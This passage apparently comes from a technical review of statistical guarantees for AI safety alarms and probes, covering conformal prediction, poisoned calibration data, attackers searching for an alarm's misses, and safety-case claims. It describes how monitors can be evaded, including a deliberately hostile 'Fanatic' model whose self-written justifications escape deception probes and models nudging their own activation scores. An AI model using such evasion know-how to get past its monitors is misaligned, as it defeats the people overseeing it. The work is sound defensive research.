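| RCP1 | Any score, fresh noise for each input | One noisy copy | Similar to BinCP with 64 to 128 copies |
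| VRCP | Access to weights, small or medium-sized network | A verifier run, or an ordinary model run if the verifier is used in calibration | CIFAR-10, budget 0.03: 4.45 or 5.02 labels |

These set sizes come from different networks, so they do not rank the methods precisely. Part of BinCP's advantage may come from its networks having been trained on noisy images, unlike VRCP's. Verification is currently impractical for large language models, which leaves smoothing. Gaussian noise cannot be added to words, so it has to be added to the numerical vectors that represent them, and the budget then limits changes to those vectors rather than to the text.

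### Attributions when features are added

Explanations also need to be robust. Alkhatib and Lowry's guarantee for attribution regions depends on the assumption that adding pixels never undoes a preserved prediction. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this fails. A classifier recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from a set of image patches, but adding three more patches changed its answer to "coral reef".

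An explanation is hard-stable at radius r if adding any set of up to r features to it leaves the prediction unchanged. There are usually too many possible additions to check, so a developer can instead estimate the stability rate, which is the share of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged, by sampling additions at random and running the classifier on each. With 150 samples, the estimate is within ten percentage points of the true rate with 90% confidence, whatever the classifier or attribution method.

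If all 299 sampled additions preserve the prediction, the formula for an alarm's minimum calibration set lets the developer be 95% confident that at most 1% of additions change it. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but it doesn't rule out a harmful addition. In their experiments, an image has 196 patches and the explanation contains 49 of them, so there are about 530,000 ways to add one to three more. If 500 of these changed the prediction, 299 random tests would miss all of them about 75% of the time, but someone searching for a harmful addition could still find one.

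An earlier method, MuS, proves hard stability only for a modified classifier that averages its predictions over randomly masked copies of the input. If each feature stays in a copy with probability λ, MuS can certify a radius of at most 1/(2λ). Keeping a quarter of the features allows a radius of up to two but considerably reduces accuracy. The sampling method needs no change to the classifier and gave informative stability rates even with up to 100 patches added.

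On image classifiers, explanations from LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, were more stable than those based on gradients. All the methods did better than randomly chosen patches. On a language model, the differences were much smaller.

Each of these certificates applies to one explanation of one input. To make a claim about new images, a developer could measure stability on held-out images and use learn-then-test to limit the share of explanations whose stability falls below a chosen rate. This would measure how often Alkhatib and Lowry's assumption fails, but only for random additions.

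### Circuits when the dataset is edited

Researchers find a circuit by running a discovery algorithm on a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles. Changing a few examples can change the circuit, which suggests that part of it reflects those particular photographs. *Certified Circuits* adapts randomized smoothing to this problem by deleting examples instead of adding noise:

1. Delete each example with a fixed probability, such as 60%, and run the discovery algorithm on the rest.
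2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component of the network appears in the circuit.
3. Include a component if it appears in significantly more than a chosen share of runs, such as 95%. Exclude it if it is absent equally often, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

If someone replaces one photograph, the algorithm deletes the replacement in 60% of runs, and the result of those runs doesn't change. At most 40% of the votes can therefore change, so a component with over 95% of the votes keeps more than 55%. With deletion probability p (here 0.6) and voting threshold τ (here 0.95), the majority survives up to log(1.5−τ)/log(p) edits, rounded down. The limit in this example is one edit, which was also the setting for the main image experiments.

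The theorem states that every certified decision stays the same within this radius, but the proof shows only that the majority vote behind each decision cannot reverse. A component that falls from 96% to 56% of the votes keeps its majority but misses the 95% threshold, so it would drop out of the circuit. Components on which the method abstained could also gain enough votes to enter. The proof therefore establishes that a certified component would still belong to a circuit chosen by simple majority vote on the edited dataset, but not that the certified circuit would be identical.

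The largest radii need particular caution. For two of the three language tasks, the paper reports certificates for 42 to 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. These use a deletion probability of 99%, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none in 37% of runs. A component could win more than 95% of the votes only if the algorithm selected it even when given no prompts, or if the code handled empty samples in a way the proof doesn't cover. The certificate for nine edits on the third task is more credible because its deletion probability of 95% leaves about five prompts per run and almost no runs empty.

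The paper's results on shifted data are measurements, not consequences of the theorem. To test a circuit, the researchers switched off the rest of the network and counted how often it still gave the right class:

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| OOD-CV (unusual contexts, poses and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (natural images chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
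| ImageNet-O (objects from outside the ImageNet classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

The certified circuits were also smaller. On ImageNet, they kept 34% of the components at their best accuracy, compared with 70% for ordinary circuits. On the language tasks, they matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary circuits with up to 80% fewer connections.

These accuracies can be misleading because the researchers tested each circuit only on images assigned to its own class. A "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. In the ImageNet-O row, the circuits output their own class for 98% of images, even though those images show none of the ImageNet classes, which suggests that this is a real concern. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show whether it can distinguish its own class from others or is merely biased towards it.

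Rerunning the discovery algorithm on the shifted images gives better evidence of stability. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their ImageNet versions than ordinary circuits did, although results for ImageNet-O varied widely. These results support the idea that removing unstable components leaves a more general circuit, but only for the datasets tested.

### What a distance limit leaves out

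Each of these guarantees covers changes up to a numerical limit, such as a distance between two images or a number of edited examples. Many changes that preserve a text's meaning are large by any such measure. A paraphrase can replace most of the words in a request, and a translation can replace all of them. *Certified Circuits* cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change a discovered circuit. Paraphrasing all 100 prompts counts as 100 edits, which is more than even the largest certificate covers.

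Robust conformal prediction guarantees coverage of the original input's true label, so it is useful only if that label is still correct after the perturbation. This assumption is reasonable for faint noise in a photograph but not for arbitrary edits to a sentence. For example, deleting "not" from "do not delete the files" is a tiny edit that reverses the instruction.

Longer contexts cause a similar problem. Adding 10,000 words of harmless text around an instruction exceeds any realistic perturbation limit, and in Biswas's tests, much shorter padding hid an injected instruction from a detector.

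The proof covers slight changes to an input that is exchangeable with the calibration data. With a new tool or a new kind of task, there may be no such input from which to measure the change. The harmless tasks that set off Gao's AgentDojo alarm too often, for example, were not altered versions of calibration tasks. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge as a limitation that their work does not link robustness to input perturbations with robustness to distribution shift. A neighbourhood of distributions can include some new inputs, but its size needs a separate justification.

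A developer can still get a guarantee for a specific way of rewriting text. For an alarm, the developer could set each harmless prompt's calibration score to the highest score among the prompt and ten machine-written paraphrases. If a new harmless prompt is exchangeable with the calibration prompts and the same system writes its paraphrases, the chance that any of the 11 versions sets off the alarm is at most α. The same method works for translations or fixed-length padding. It doesn't require a measure of distance between texts, but it covers only the rewriting process used in calibration, and an attacker could use another.

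## Judging the guarantee when an adversary or the model chooses the inputs

A coverage guarantee limits how often errors occur when inputs arrive as they did in calibration. It offers little protection against someone who looks for the errors. Suppose an alarm misses 5% of the requests in a large collection of attacks. An attacker who sends only requests from that 5% succeeds every time, although the 5% figure is still correct for the collection. The same argument applies to any coverage guarantee:

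1. Once the threshold is fixed, the cases on which the method errs form a set, E.
2. A guarantee at error rate α limits the probability of E under the calibration distribution.
3. Unless the guarantee is vacuous, E usually contains something.
4. Someone who can find members of E and submit them makes every case an error.

This attacker multiplies the density of cases in E by 20 and removes all the others. The resulting distribution has a total variation distance of 0.95 and a chi-square distance of 19 from the calibration distribution. At either distance, the robust methods' worst-case bound on the error rate is exactly 100%, and this attacker reaches it. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% makes E smaller and perhaps harder to find, but an attacker who finds it still succeeds every time.

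Attackers may barely change the overall error rate. If they supply 1% of all cases and take them all from E, the rate rises from 5% to 5.95%, which a developer who watches the average could easily overlook.

Guarantees for bounded perturbations remove from E only the slightly altered versions of inputs that the method would otherwise get right. Online methods can control the long-run error rate even against an adversary who reacts to earlier decisions, as in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026). But controlling that rate doesn't guarantee any particular case.

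### How hard the errors are to find

The argument assumes that the attacker can find members of E. An attacker who can only draw at random from the same collection of attacks has a 5% chance of success each time, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the alarm catches only 80% of attacks, 14 attempts are enough. Limiting the attacker to k random draws keeps the probability of any success to at most k times the miss rate. This bound fails once attackers learn from their failures, because their later attempts no longer come from the same distribution.

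Attackers may also find it hard to change their inputs. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study populations that react to a deployed model, such as loan applicants who adjust to a lending rule. They want coverage to hold at equilibrium, when retraining no longer changes the model. They measure the strength of the reaction by L, the most that the data distribution can move, in total variation, per unit of change in the model. In their example, L is small when inputs are hard to change. If L is one or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and informative sets in every such environment. If L is below one, a guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1−L)². Compared with L = 0, this is four times as much data for L = 0.5, about 11 times for 0.7 and 100 times for 0.9.

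Attackers who aim just below a threshold can easily reword their prompts when it moves, so their inputs are very sensitive to it. Suppose such attacks make up 1% of traffic and all score within 0.01 of the threshold. If the developer lowers the threshold by 0.01, the attackers reword their prompts to score below the new one, which changes the distribution of traffic by 0.01 in total variation. L is then at least one, and the positive results no longer apply. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a method that maintains coverage when people change their inputs in response to a model, but a developer would need to know roughly how attackers respond.

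Randomising the alarm threshold makes it harder for an attacker to stay just below it. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) cites earlier work in which this could force strategic attackers into less efficient attacks. For example, if the system draws a new threshold uniformly between 0.70 and 0.90 for each request, an attack that scores 0.80 gets through half the time. But an attack that scores below 0.70 always gets through, and an attacker whose attack scores 0.80 can try again after a failure. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore no higher than the lowest alarm probability a harmful request can achieve.

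Random audits guarantee a minimum chance of detecting a harmful request. If a developer sends a random 5% of all requests to a reviewer who always recognises harm, each harmful request has at least a 5% chance of being caught, whatever its probe score. Over 20 harmful requests, the audits have a 64% chance of catching at least one.

Developers can also restrict access to the scores. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested how much this helps for language models that read other agents' answers before giving their own. The simulated attackers did not know the correct answers, and each targeted 10% of the questions:

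| Information used to choose the questions | Fall in coverage on those questions |
|---|---|
| The system's reported confidence | 40.2 percentage points |
| Only the system's prediction sets | 37.9 points |
| Another model, with no access to the system | 36.4 points |
| None (random choice) | 14.3 points |

Removing all access reduced the damage by less than four points, presumably because the same questions are difficult for different models. The first attack lowered coverage over all questions only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

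### False alarms and missed attacks

Attackers are less able to break a false-alarm guarantee, because they usually control the harmful requests and not the harmless ones. Rewording an attack doesn't change the scores of harmless requests, so those requests set off the alarm as often as before.

A guarantee on false alarms implies little about detection. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested *ConformalGuard*, a method for deciding when a classifier's score should trigger action, by calibrating three email classifiers on the same 2,000 legitimate emails with a false-alarm budget of 1%. All three stayed within the budget on test emails. A fine-tuned BERT model detected 99.5% of the spam and phishing emails with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 87.5% with a rate of 0.8%, and GPT-4o detected 56.4% with a rate of 0.1%. The guarantee would still have held if attackers had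 reworded their emails until the classifiers detected none of them.

GPT-4o did badly partly because it gave only ten distinct scores, too few to set a precise threshold. Breaking ties at random raised its detection rate to 80.0%, but 17.2% of its decisions then depended on the random draw. An attacker could exploit this by resending the same email.

Attackers sometimes want to cause false alarms too, for instance to overwhelm reviewers until the developer turns the alarm off. They could do this by sending harmless requests that score high, or by planting text in documents that other people's agents will read. Harmless traffic would then no longer resemble the calibration data, and the false-alarm guarantee would fail.

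| What the attacker changes | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Stays the same | Can fall to zero |
| Harmless requests | Can exceed the limit | Stays the same |
| Calibration data, by adding high scores | Falls | Falls |
| Calibration data, by adding low scores | Can exceed the limit | Rises |

A developer can calibrate an alarm on known attacks and certify that it catches, say, 90% of attacks like them. That is useful evidence about similar attacks, but an attacker can design a different one. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (2022) models this evasion as a game. In this model, if the detector isn't designed to account for the attacker's adaptation, its detection rate falls exponentially as the attacker distorts the signal more.

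### Poisoned calibration data

The calibration data determine the threshold, so tampering with them can affect both error rates. The company with 1,000 harmless calibration cases set its threshold at the 39th highest score. An attacker who replaced 39 of those cases with extremely high-scoring ones could push the threshold above every genuine score. A 1% budget requires at least 299 cases, and with exactly 299 the threshold is the highest score, so one planted case would be enough.

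Pushing the false-alarm rate over its limit takes many more planted cases than weakening detection does, unless the attacker can choose which genuine cases to remove. If very low-scoring planted cases replaced a random 240 of the company's 1,000, the threshold would be the 39th highest of the remaining 760 genuine scores. The alarm would then fire on 38 of those 760, or exactly 5%. Poisoning therefore threatens detection first, and monitoring the false-alarm rate would not reveal the attack because weakening detection lowers that rate.

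Undetected attacks in the calibration data have the same effect, even if nobody put them there for that purpose. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) compared tests with different shares of outliers hidden among the normal cases. The false-alarm rate was 3.0% with clean data, 2.7% with 1% contamination and 1.6% with 5% contamination. The share of outliers detected fell from 36.8% at 1% contamination to 29.0% at 5%. Discarding suspicious cases without checking them overcorrected, raising the false-alarm rate to 5.4%. Checking labels before discarding cases kept the false-alarm rate at 2.2% and raised detection to about 35%.

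Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, limit the influence of each planted case. They divide the calibration data into subsets, build a prediction set from each, and keep only the labels that enough of these sets contain. Adding or deleting one case affects only one subset, so they can certify how many changes a final set can withstand without gaining or losing a label. They also split the training data, train a separate classifier on each part, and count the classifiers' votes.

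Their rule for how many sets must agree comes from a binomial distribution, which assumes the sets' errors are independent, but the errors are correlated because all the sets judge the same new case. With ten subsets of 99 cases and a 90% target, a label needs eight votes, and coverage is about 89% if no scores are tied. The shortfall is small, but a developer should test coverage on clean data instead of relying on the theorem. A simpler version for an alarm calibrates 11 thresholds on separate subsets and uses the median. Planted cases in up to five subsets cannot push the median outside the range of the thresholds from the untouched subsets.

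The most direct protection is to keep attackers' inputs out of the calibration set. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that threshold repairs based on live traffic were biased or vulnerable to poisoning and to changes in the share of harmful requests. Measuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most damaging model updates. But a trusted set may not resemble real traffic, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with curated prompts. Developers therefore have to sample real traffic and check the samples, especially those with high scores.

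### When the system selects its own cases

A system can also change its own inputs without an attacker. For example, a developer might use a probe to choose which transcripts reviewers label next. Each new label changes the probe, which changes the next choice. In this kind of shift, called feedback covariate shift, the new inputs depend on the earlier data, so a fixed density ratio cannot describe it.

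*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate the right weights when the system's selection rule is known. As in ordinary weighted conformal prediction, a case's weight is the probability that it is the new one, given all the cases but not the order in which they arrived.

Suppose the collection contains transcripts A and B. One was drawn at random, with each equally likely, and the system learned from it before selecting the other as the new case. The system would select B with probability 0.8 after learning from A, and A with probability 0.4 after learning from B. The probability that B is the new case is therefore 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds. To calculate this, the developer has to work out what the system would have selected after seeing different data.

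The outcome probabilities cancel, as they do under ordinary covariate shift, as long as the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. But the calculation quickly becomes large. With 32 random cases followed by five selected ones, it has to cover about 52 million orderings. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights from only the last few selections, and using the last two reduces the number of orderings to about 1,300. The theorem requires exact weights, so the evidence for the approximation is experimental. In simulated protein design, the approximation kept coverage above the target for ten rounds, while coverage under ordinary conformal prediction fell below it. Some of the prediction intervals were infinitely wide. Limiting how strongly the system favoured promising proteins kept the intervals finite but made the search less aggressive.

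*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies related weights to an AI system that updates an initially safe policy. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that the resulting guarantee also requires exact weights and holds only on average over calibration sets, so the risk may be too high for the set a developer has.

These methods work because the developer controls the selection rule and can calculate its probabilities. An outside attacker's selection rule is unknown and can change at any time.

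### When other agents change the scores

Weights cannot help when the inputs stay the same but the model scores them differently. Hu and Su calibrated four open-weight language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. When they then tested the models on questions where other agents had all given the same wrong answer, average coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Coverage rose to about 94% when the other agents all gave the correct answer.

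Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift. As with a change in quantization, the input distribution stays the same, so the weights have nothing to correct. A developer could count the other agents' messages as part of the input, but would then need a density ratio for messages that an attacker can choose freely.

Coverage for a predictor that combined the four models fell to 76% overall, but it fell from 87% to 47% on questions where the model's confidence in the correct answer had been just high enough to include it. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B, although the two were about equally confident when answering alone. How often a model changed its answer under pressure was a better guide to its coverage than that confidence, so developers can use a stress test to compare models before deployment.

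Wrong prediction sets can lead directly to wrong actions. Hu and Su tested a system that acts alone if the set contains one answer and otherwise asks a human. When pressure changed the combined predictor's answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12.1% of the time. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, the figure was 71.4%. Calibrating under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but the system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% under normal conditions. This calibration also requires the developer to know in advance what kind of pressure the attacker will apply.

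Something similar can happen to activation monitors without an attacker. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) scored the same sentence repeatedly as a conversation continued. Scores from safety monitors drifted by tens of points on a 100-point scale, even when the feedback in the conversation was random. A threshold calibrated on the first turn may therefore be badly wrong by the twentieth. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that existing probe designs generalized poorly from short contexts to long ones, and proposed new designs that handle long contexts better. Calibration cases need to match deployment in the requests, the messages surrounding them and the overall length.

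### Models that influence their own probe scores

A monitored model produces the activations that the probe reads, so a change in the model can weaken the probe without any change in the model's behaviour. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, compared two small models that gave hostile replies to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave no reasons. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification that presented hostility as a way of protecting the user. Both were hostile in about 95% of cases or more. These are the shares of cases that the probes flagged as deceptive in the versions based on Mistral 7B:

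| When the probe read the activations | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply (middle layers) | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| During the reply, after any reasoning of its own | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| During a reply written by the researcher | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

Haralambiev concludes that probes detect an internal conflict between what a model believes and what it does, and that a sincerely misaligned model has no such conflict. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The first probe flagged the original, harmless model in 33% of cases, so it would be unreliable even for detecting liars. The second probe missed the Fanatic only when the model had written its own justification. It caught the same model when Haralambiev had written a justification with the same meaning, so the exact wording mattered.

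The Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where deceptive reference examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. That is far outside the normal range for honesty, so a second threshold for unusually high scores might have caught it. Whatever the model believed, a detection rate measured on knowingly deceptive models may not apply to a model that does the same harm for another reason.

The paper also proves that no efficient method can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as complex as a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic rule whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Haralambiev argues that this extends to probes because activations can be computed efficiently from inputs. But activations also depend on the model's weights, which would have to contain the key. A model that acts on the trigger must first compute whether it is present, so some of its activations encode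 the result. Finding those activations might be difficult, but the theorem doesn't show that it is impossible. The trigger in the experiment was also far simpler, since any reader can recognise a question about losing weight.

Training can teach a model to evade probes, so that its probe scores improve but its behaviour does not. There is therefore debate about whether developers should ever use probes in training, since they might lose a way to check the result. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) provides evidence that developers can train against probes without losing this check. When the researchers kept updating the probes as the model changed, its behaviour improved. On a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75, with no loss of general ability. New probes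 trained on the resulting models detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. For harmfulness, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models.

These results concern new probes, so a certificate for a probe calibrated before the training would no longer apply. The new probes were tested on examples from the same source as their training data, and AUROC doesn't give the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. As a side effect of the training, models trained against harmfulness probes rarely refused harmful requests openly, and often misread them as harmless or produced garbled text. The study did not test attacks designed to defeat the method. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes robustness to models that deliberately evade monitoring as an open question, particularly if developers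 use probe scores in training.

Without further training, current open-weight models seem to have little direct control over their activations. Baldelli and colleagues told ten models, with 9 to 32 billion parameters, to raise or lower a score computed from their activations while repeating a fixed sentence. The models saw the score after each turn. By the last turn, the gap in score between the two instructions was 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points on a 100-point scale for three models, and at most 0.2 for the others. When the score came from one of six safety monitors, none of the eight models tested learned to lower it, and one learned to raise it by about a point. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models represented a word less strongly when told not to think about it than when told to think about it, but still more strongly than the baseline.

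Even a one-point change could matter if many attacks score close to the threshold, as the SAA attacks did for the MTK detector on Llama-2.

The models also influenced their scores much more when they could choose their own words. In that version of the experiment, which did not use the safety monitors' scores, one model moved its score by 24 points. Models writing sentences for each other had similar success, so the effect probably came from learning which sentences score well, which does not require access to one's own activations. A deployed model normally writes its own text, so a test with fixed sentences leaves out the easier way for it to change its score. To measure this risk, a developer should let the model choose its words while still requiring it to complete the harmful task, and count how often the alarm fires.

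## Writing a safety claim that the guarantee can support

A company deciding whether to deploy an AI system needs to know whether the whole system is safe enough, and an alarm's error rate is only part of the evidence it needs. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power combine such evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for that claim, and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

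The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI example that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with nothing to connect the two. A false-alarm guarantee invites the same mistake. To get from "the alarm flags at most 5% of harmless requests" to "the alarm prevents serious harm", a developer has to show that:

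1. reviewers have time to examine every alarm;
2. harmful requests set off the alarm;
3. reviewers recognise harm when they see it;
4. they can stop it in time without making matters worse.

The guarantee supports only the first step. Even the last step needs evidence. Gao cites research in which acting on an accurate failure predictor's warnings made AI agents less successful.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates empirical evidence, which comes from testing behaviour, from mechanistic evidence, which explains it. A probe reads the model's activations, but its certified false-alarm rate is still empirical evidence. The rate measures how often the probe raises false alarms and doesn't explain why the model produced the activations that triggered them.

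Different parts of a system may need different kinds of guarantee. Formal verification covers every case within a stated model or set of perturbations, while conformal methods give a probability that depends on assumptions about the data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, argues that neither is a weaker version of the other and recommends stating which one applies to each component.

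### One claim in full

Suppose a company's customers send it one million requests a month. It draws 1,000 harmless ones at random from November's traffic and sets its alarm at the 39th highest score, as the binomial rule requires for a 5% budget. Its safety case could then contain this claim:

> From 1 December 2026, the alarm will flag at most 5% of customers' harmless requests to version 4 of the model. A request includes everything the model does to carry it out, and the alarm flags it if any probe score during the request exceeds 0.83. We have 95% confidence in this limit for November's traffic, and we assume that later harmless requests resemble November's. The claim expires on 28 February 2027. It is void earlier if we change the model, the probe, the system prompt or the tools, or if 12 or more of the 100 harmless requests in a weekly audit set off the alarm.

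The event is a false alarm, the population is harmless requests to one version of the model, and the unit is a whole request. The 95% confidence applies only to November because the company has no sample from the following months. Each assumption behind the claim needs its own check:

| Assumption | Check |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 requests are a random sample of November's harmless traffic | An auditor reruns the sampling code on the traffic log and gets the same requests |
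| Reviewers labelled them correctly | A second reviewer, who can't see the scores, reads the 39 highest-scoring requests and every request excluded as harmful |
| Nobody used these requests to train or choose the probe | Dated digital fingerprints show that the company froze the probe before drawing the sample |
| The deployed alarm computes the same scores as in calibration | The company replays the recorded requests and responses through the deployed system after every software release |
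| Later harmless requests resemble November's | Reviewers label a random sample every week and count the false alarms |

The second reviewer looks for two errors. If the first reviewer wrongly excluded a harmless request with a high score, the threshold may be too low and false alarms may exceed the limit. If a harmful request remained in the sample, the threshold may be too high. In that case the limit still holds, but more attacks get through.

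The audit's trigger must balance the risk of wrongly voiding the claim against the risk of missing a real increase in false alarms. If the true rate is exactly 5%, a trigger of ten false alarms in 100 would wrongly void the claim at least once in 13 weekly audits about 31% of the time. A trigger of 12 reduces this to about 5%. With that higher trigger, if the true rate rose to 11%, each audit would have a 42% chance of detecting the change, and three audits together would have about an 80% chance. The company may therefore exceed its limit for several weeks before it finds out. After three months, the audits will also have produced 1,300 newly labelled requests, which the company can use to calibrate the threshold for its next claim.

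No real traffic is perfectly exchangeable with last month's. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, recommend listing the idealisations in a safety case and arguing that each is "true enough" for the decision. Whether exchangeability is true enough here depends on how many alarms the reviewers can handle. If they can examine 60,000 a month, a false-alarm rate of 5.9% would violate the claim but stay within their capacity. A rate of 11% would send them about 110,000.

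A company that rents its model from another developer may not know when the model changes, so it can't tell whether the claim is still valid. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers supply a safety case for the model itself, which customers could build into their own, but found that developers don't currently do this.

The expiry date addresses a broader criticism by Feakins and colleagues, who argue that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release when they should cover a system from the start of development until its retirement. Otherwise, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. Outside reviewers can help prevent this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports new concerns about a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, and these concerns affected how far decision-makers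 could rely on it.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose 100 of the company's one million monthly requests are harmful. If the alarm detects 70% of them and flags 5% of harmless requests, it catches 70, misses 30 and raises about 50,000 false alarms. Only one alarm in 715 is genuine. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing every alarm takes about 4,200 hours a month, which is full-time work for 26 people.

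A lower false-alarm rate helps considerably, but certifying it takes more harmless calibration cases. The table assumes that detection stays at 70%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | Genuine alarms | Minimum calibration cases, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 715 | 59 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 144 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 15 | 2,995 |
| 0.007% | 70 | 1 in 2 | 42,795 |

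In practice, detection falls as the threshold rises, as it did for the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested.

A company could instead keep the 5% budget and send each alarm to a second, more expensive check. If that check passed on 90% of the genuine alarms and 2% of the false ones, people would see about 1,060 alarms, 63 of them genuine. The system would catch 63% of harmful requests instead of 70%.

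The 30 missed requests are hard to find because they are among almost 950,000 that the alarm didn't flag. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of these, they have only a 27% chance of finding even one missed attack. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, that the alarm missed no more than about 285. Given the 70 known catches, the detection rate could then be as low as 20%. An audit large enough to check the false-alarm rate precisely can therefore provide very little information about misses.

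Some safety claims concern errors that must themselves be rare, such as an agent deleting a customer's data. To certify a rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a developer needs 29,956 independent cases without an error, drawn from the same distribution as future cases. If one error occurs, the developer needs about 47,400 cases. At this company, a rate of one in 10,000 would still allow 100 errors a month. To certify an average of at most one a month, the company would need about three million error-free cases, or three months of traffic with every outcome checked.

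The choice of unit also matters. If 30,000 test requests came from 500 accounts, and requests from the same account always succeeded or failed together, a test with no errors would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 0.6%.

The number of test cases required also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems for regulators with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. It acknowledges that the bound can be so conservative that developers have to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough. For an error rate of one in 10,000, the bound would require about 150 million error-free cases, 5,000 times the 29,956 required by the exact calculation. A better formula can bring the requirement down to 29,956 cases, but no lower.

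*Bounding the Black Box* also points out that regulators have to accept some chance that a certified rate is wrong. If 20 developers each made an independent claim at exactly 95% confidence, there would be a 64% chance that at least one true rate exceeded its limit.

### From well-supported claims to unsupported ones

The same alarm can appear in claims of very different strength. The following are in order, starting with the best supported:

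| Claim | What the guarantee contributes | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers will receive a manageable number of false alarms | A limit on the false-alarm rate | Traffic volume, review capacity and checks for shift |
| We will notice when the threshold needs recalibrating | A promised rate to compare with new results | Regular labels from deployment |
| The alarm adds protection to our other monitors | A known cost of running it | Results for all the monitors on the same attacks |
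| The alarm misses few harmful requests in ordinary traffic | A limit on misses, if calibrated on harmful cases | A random sample of harmful requests from deployment |
| The model is not deceiving us | Almost nothing | Known cases of deception like those to come |

The best-supported claim is that the review load is bounded, because reviewers care about the total number of alarms, which an average rate controls. The average can still hide an unfair burden. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a text-only monitor with a 5% budget flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall but 14.3% of those that used the messaging service Slack.

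Bellotti and Zhao recommend treating a loss of coverage as a warning that the data have changed and the developer may need to rebuild the model. They add that checking coverage can also show whether a correction such as reweighting has worked. Too many false alarms show that something has changed, but the number can stay normal when only the attacks have changed.

To claim that the alarm is a useful extra layer, a developer has to know whether it catches attacks that the other layers miss. Suppose the probe misses 30 of 100 attacks and a text monitor misses 40. If their misses are independent, 12 attacks get past both. If the text monitor misses every attack that the probe misses, 30 get past both, and the text monitor adds no protection even though its false alarms still have to be reviewed.

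Gao lists eight things that a claim about an alarm should specify, including what a text-only monitor could detect at the same moment. On AgentDojo, with a 10% budget, a text-only monitor caught 22 of 38 unsafe cases, and adding the probe caught the same 22. Unless a probe improves on such a comparator, Gao would let a developer claim only that it can read some information from the activations. Two of the four monitors met this second standard. None met the third, which requires an alarm that works at its stated budget on new cases.

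A limit on misses is possible in principle. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) calibrates an alarm to a miss rate that the user chooses. But in flight testing, nobody is trying to evade the alarm, and engineers can record which flights became unsafe. The company would need at least 29 harmful requests to certify a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, it would have to label about 290,000 random requests to find that many. The limit would cover harmful requests that resemble this sample, but not those from an attacker who searches for requests the alarm misses.

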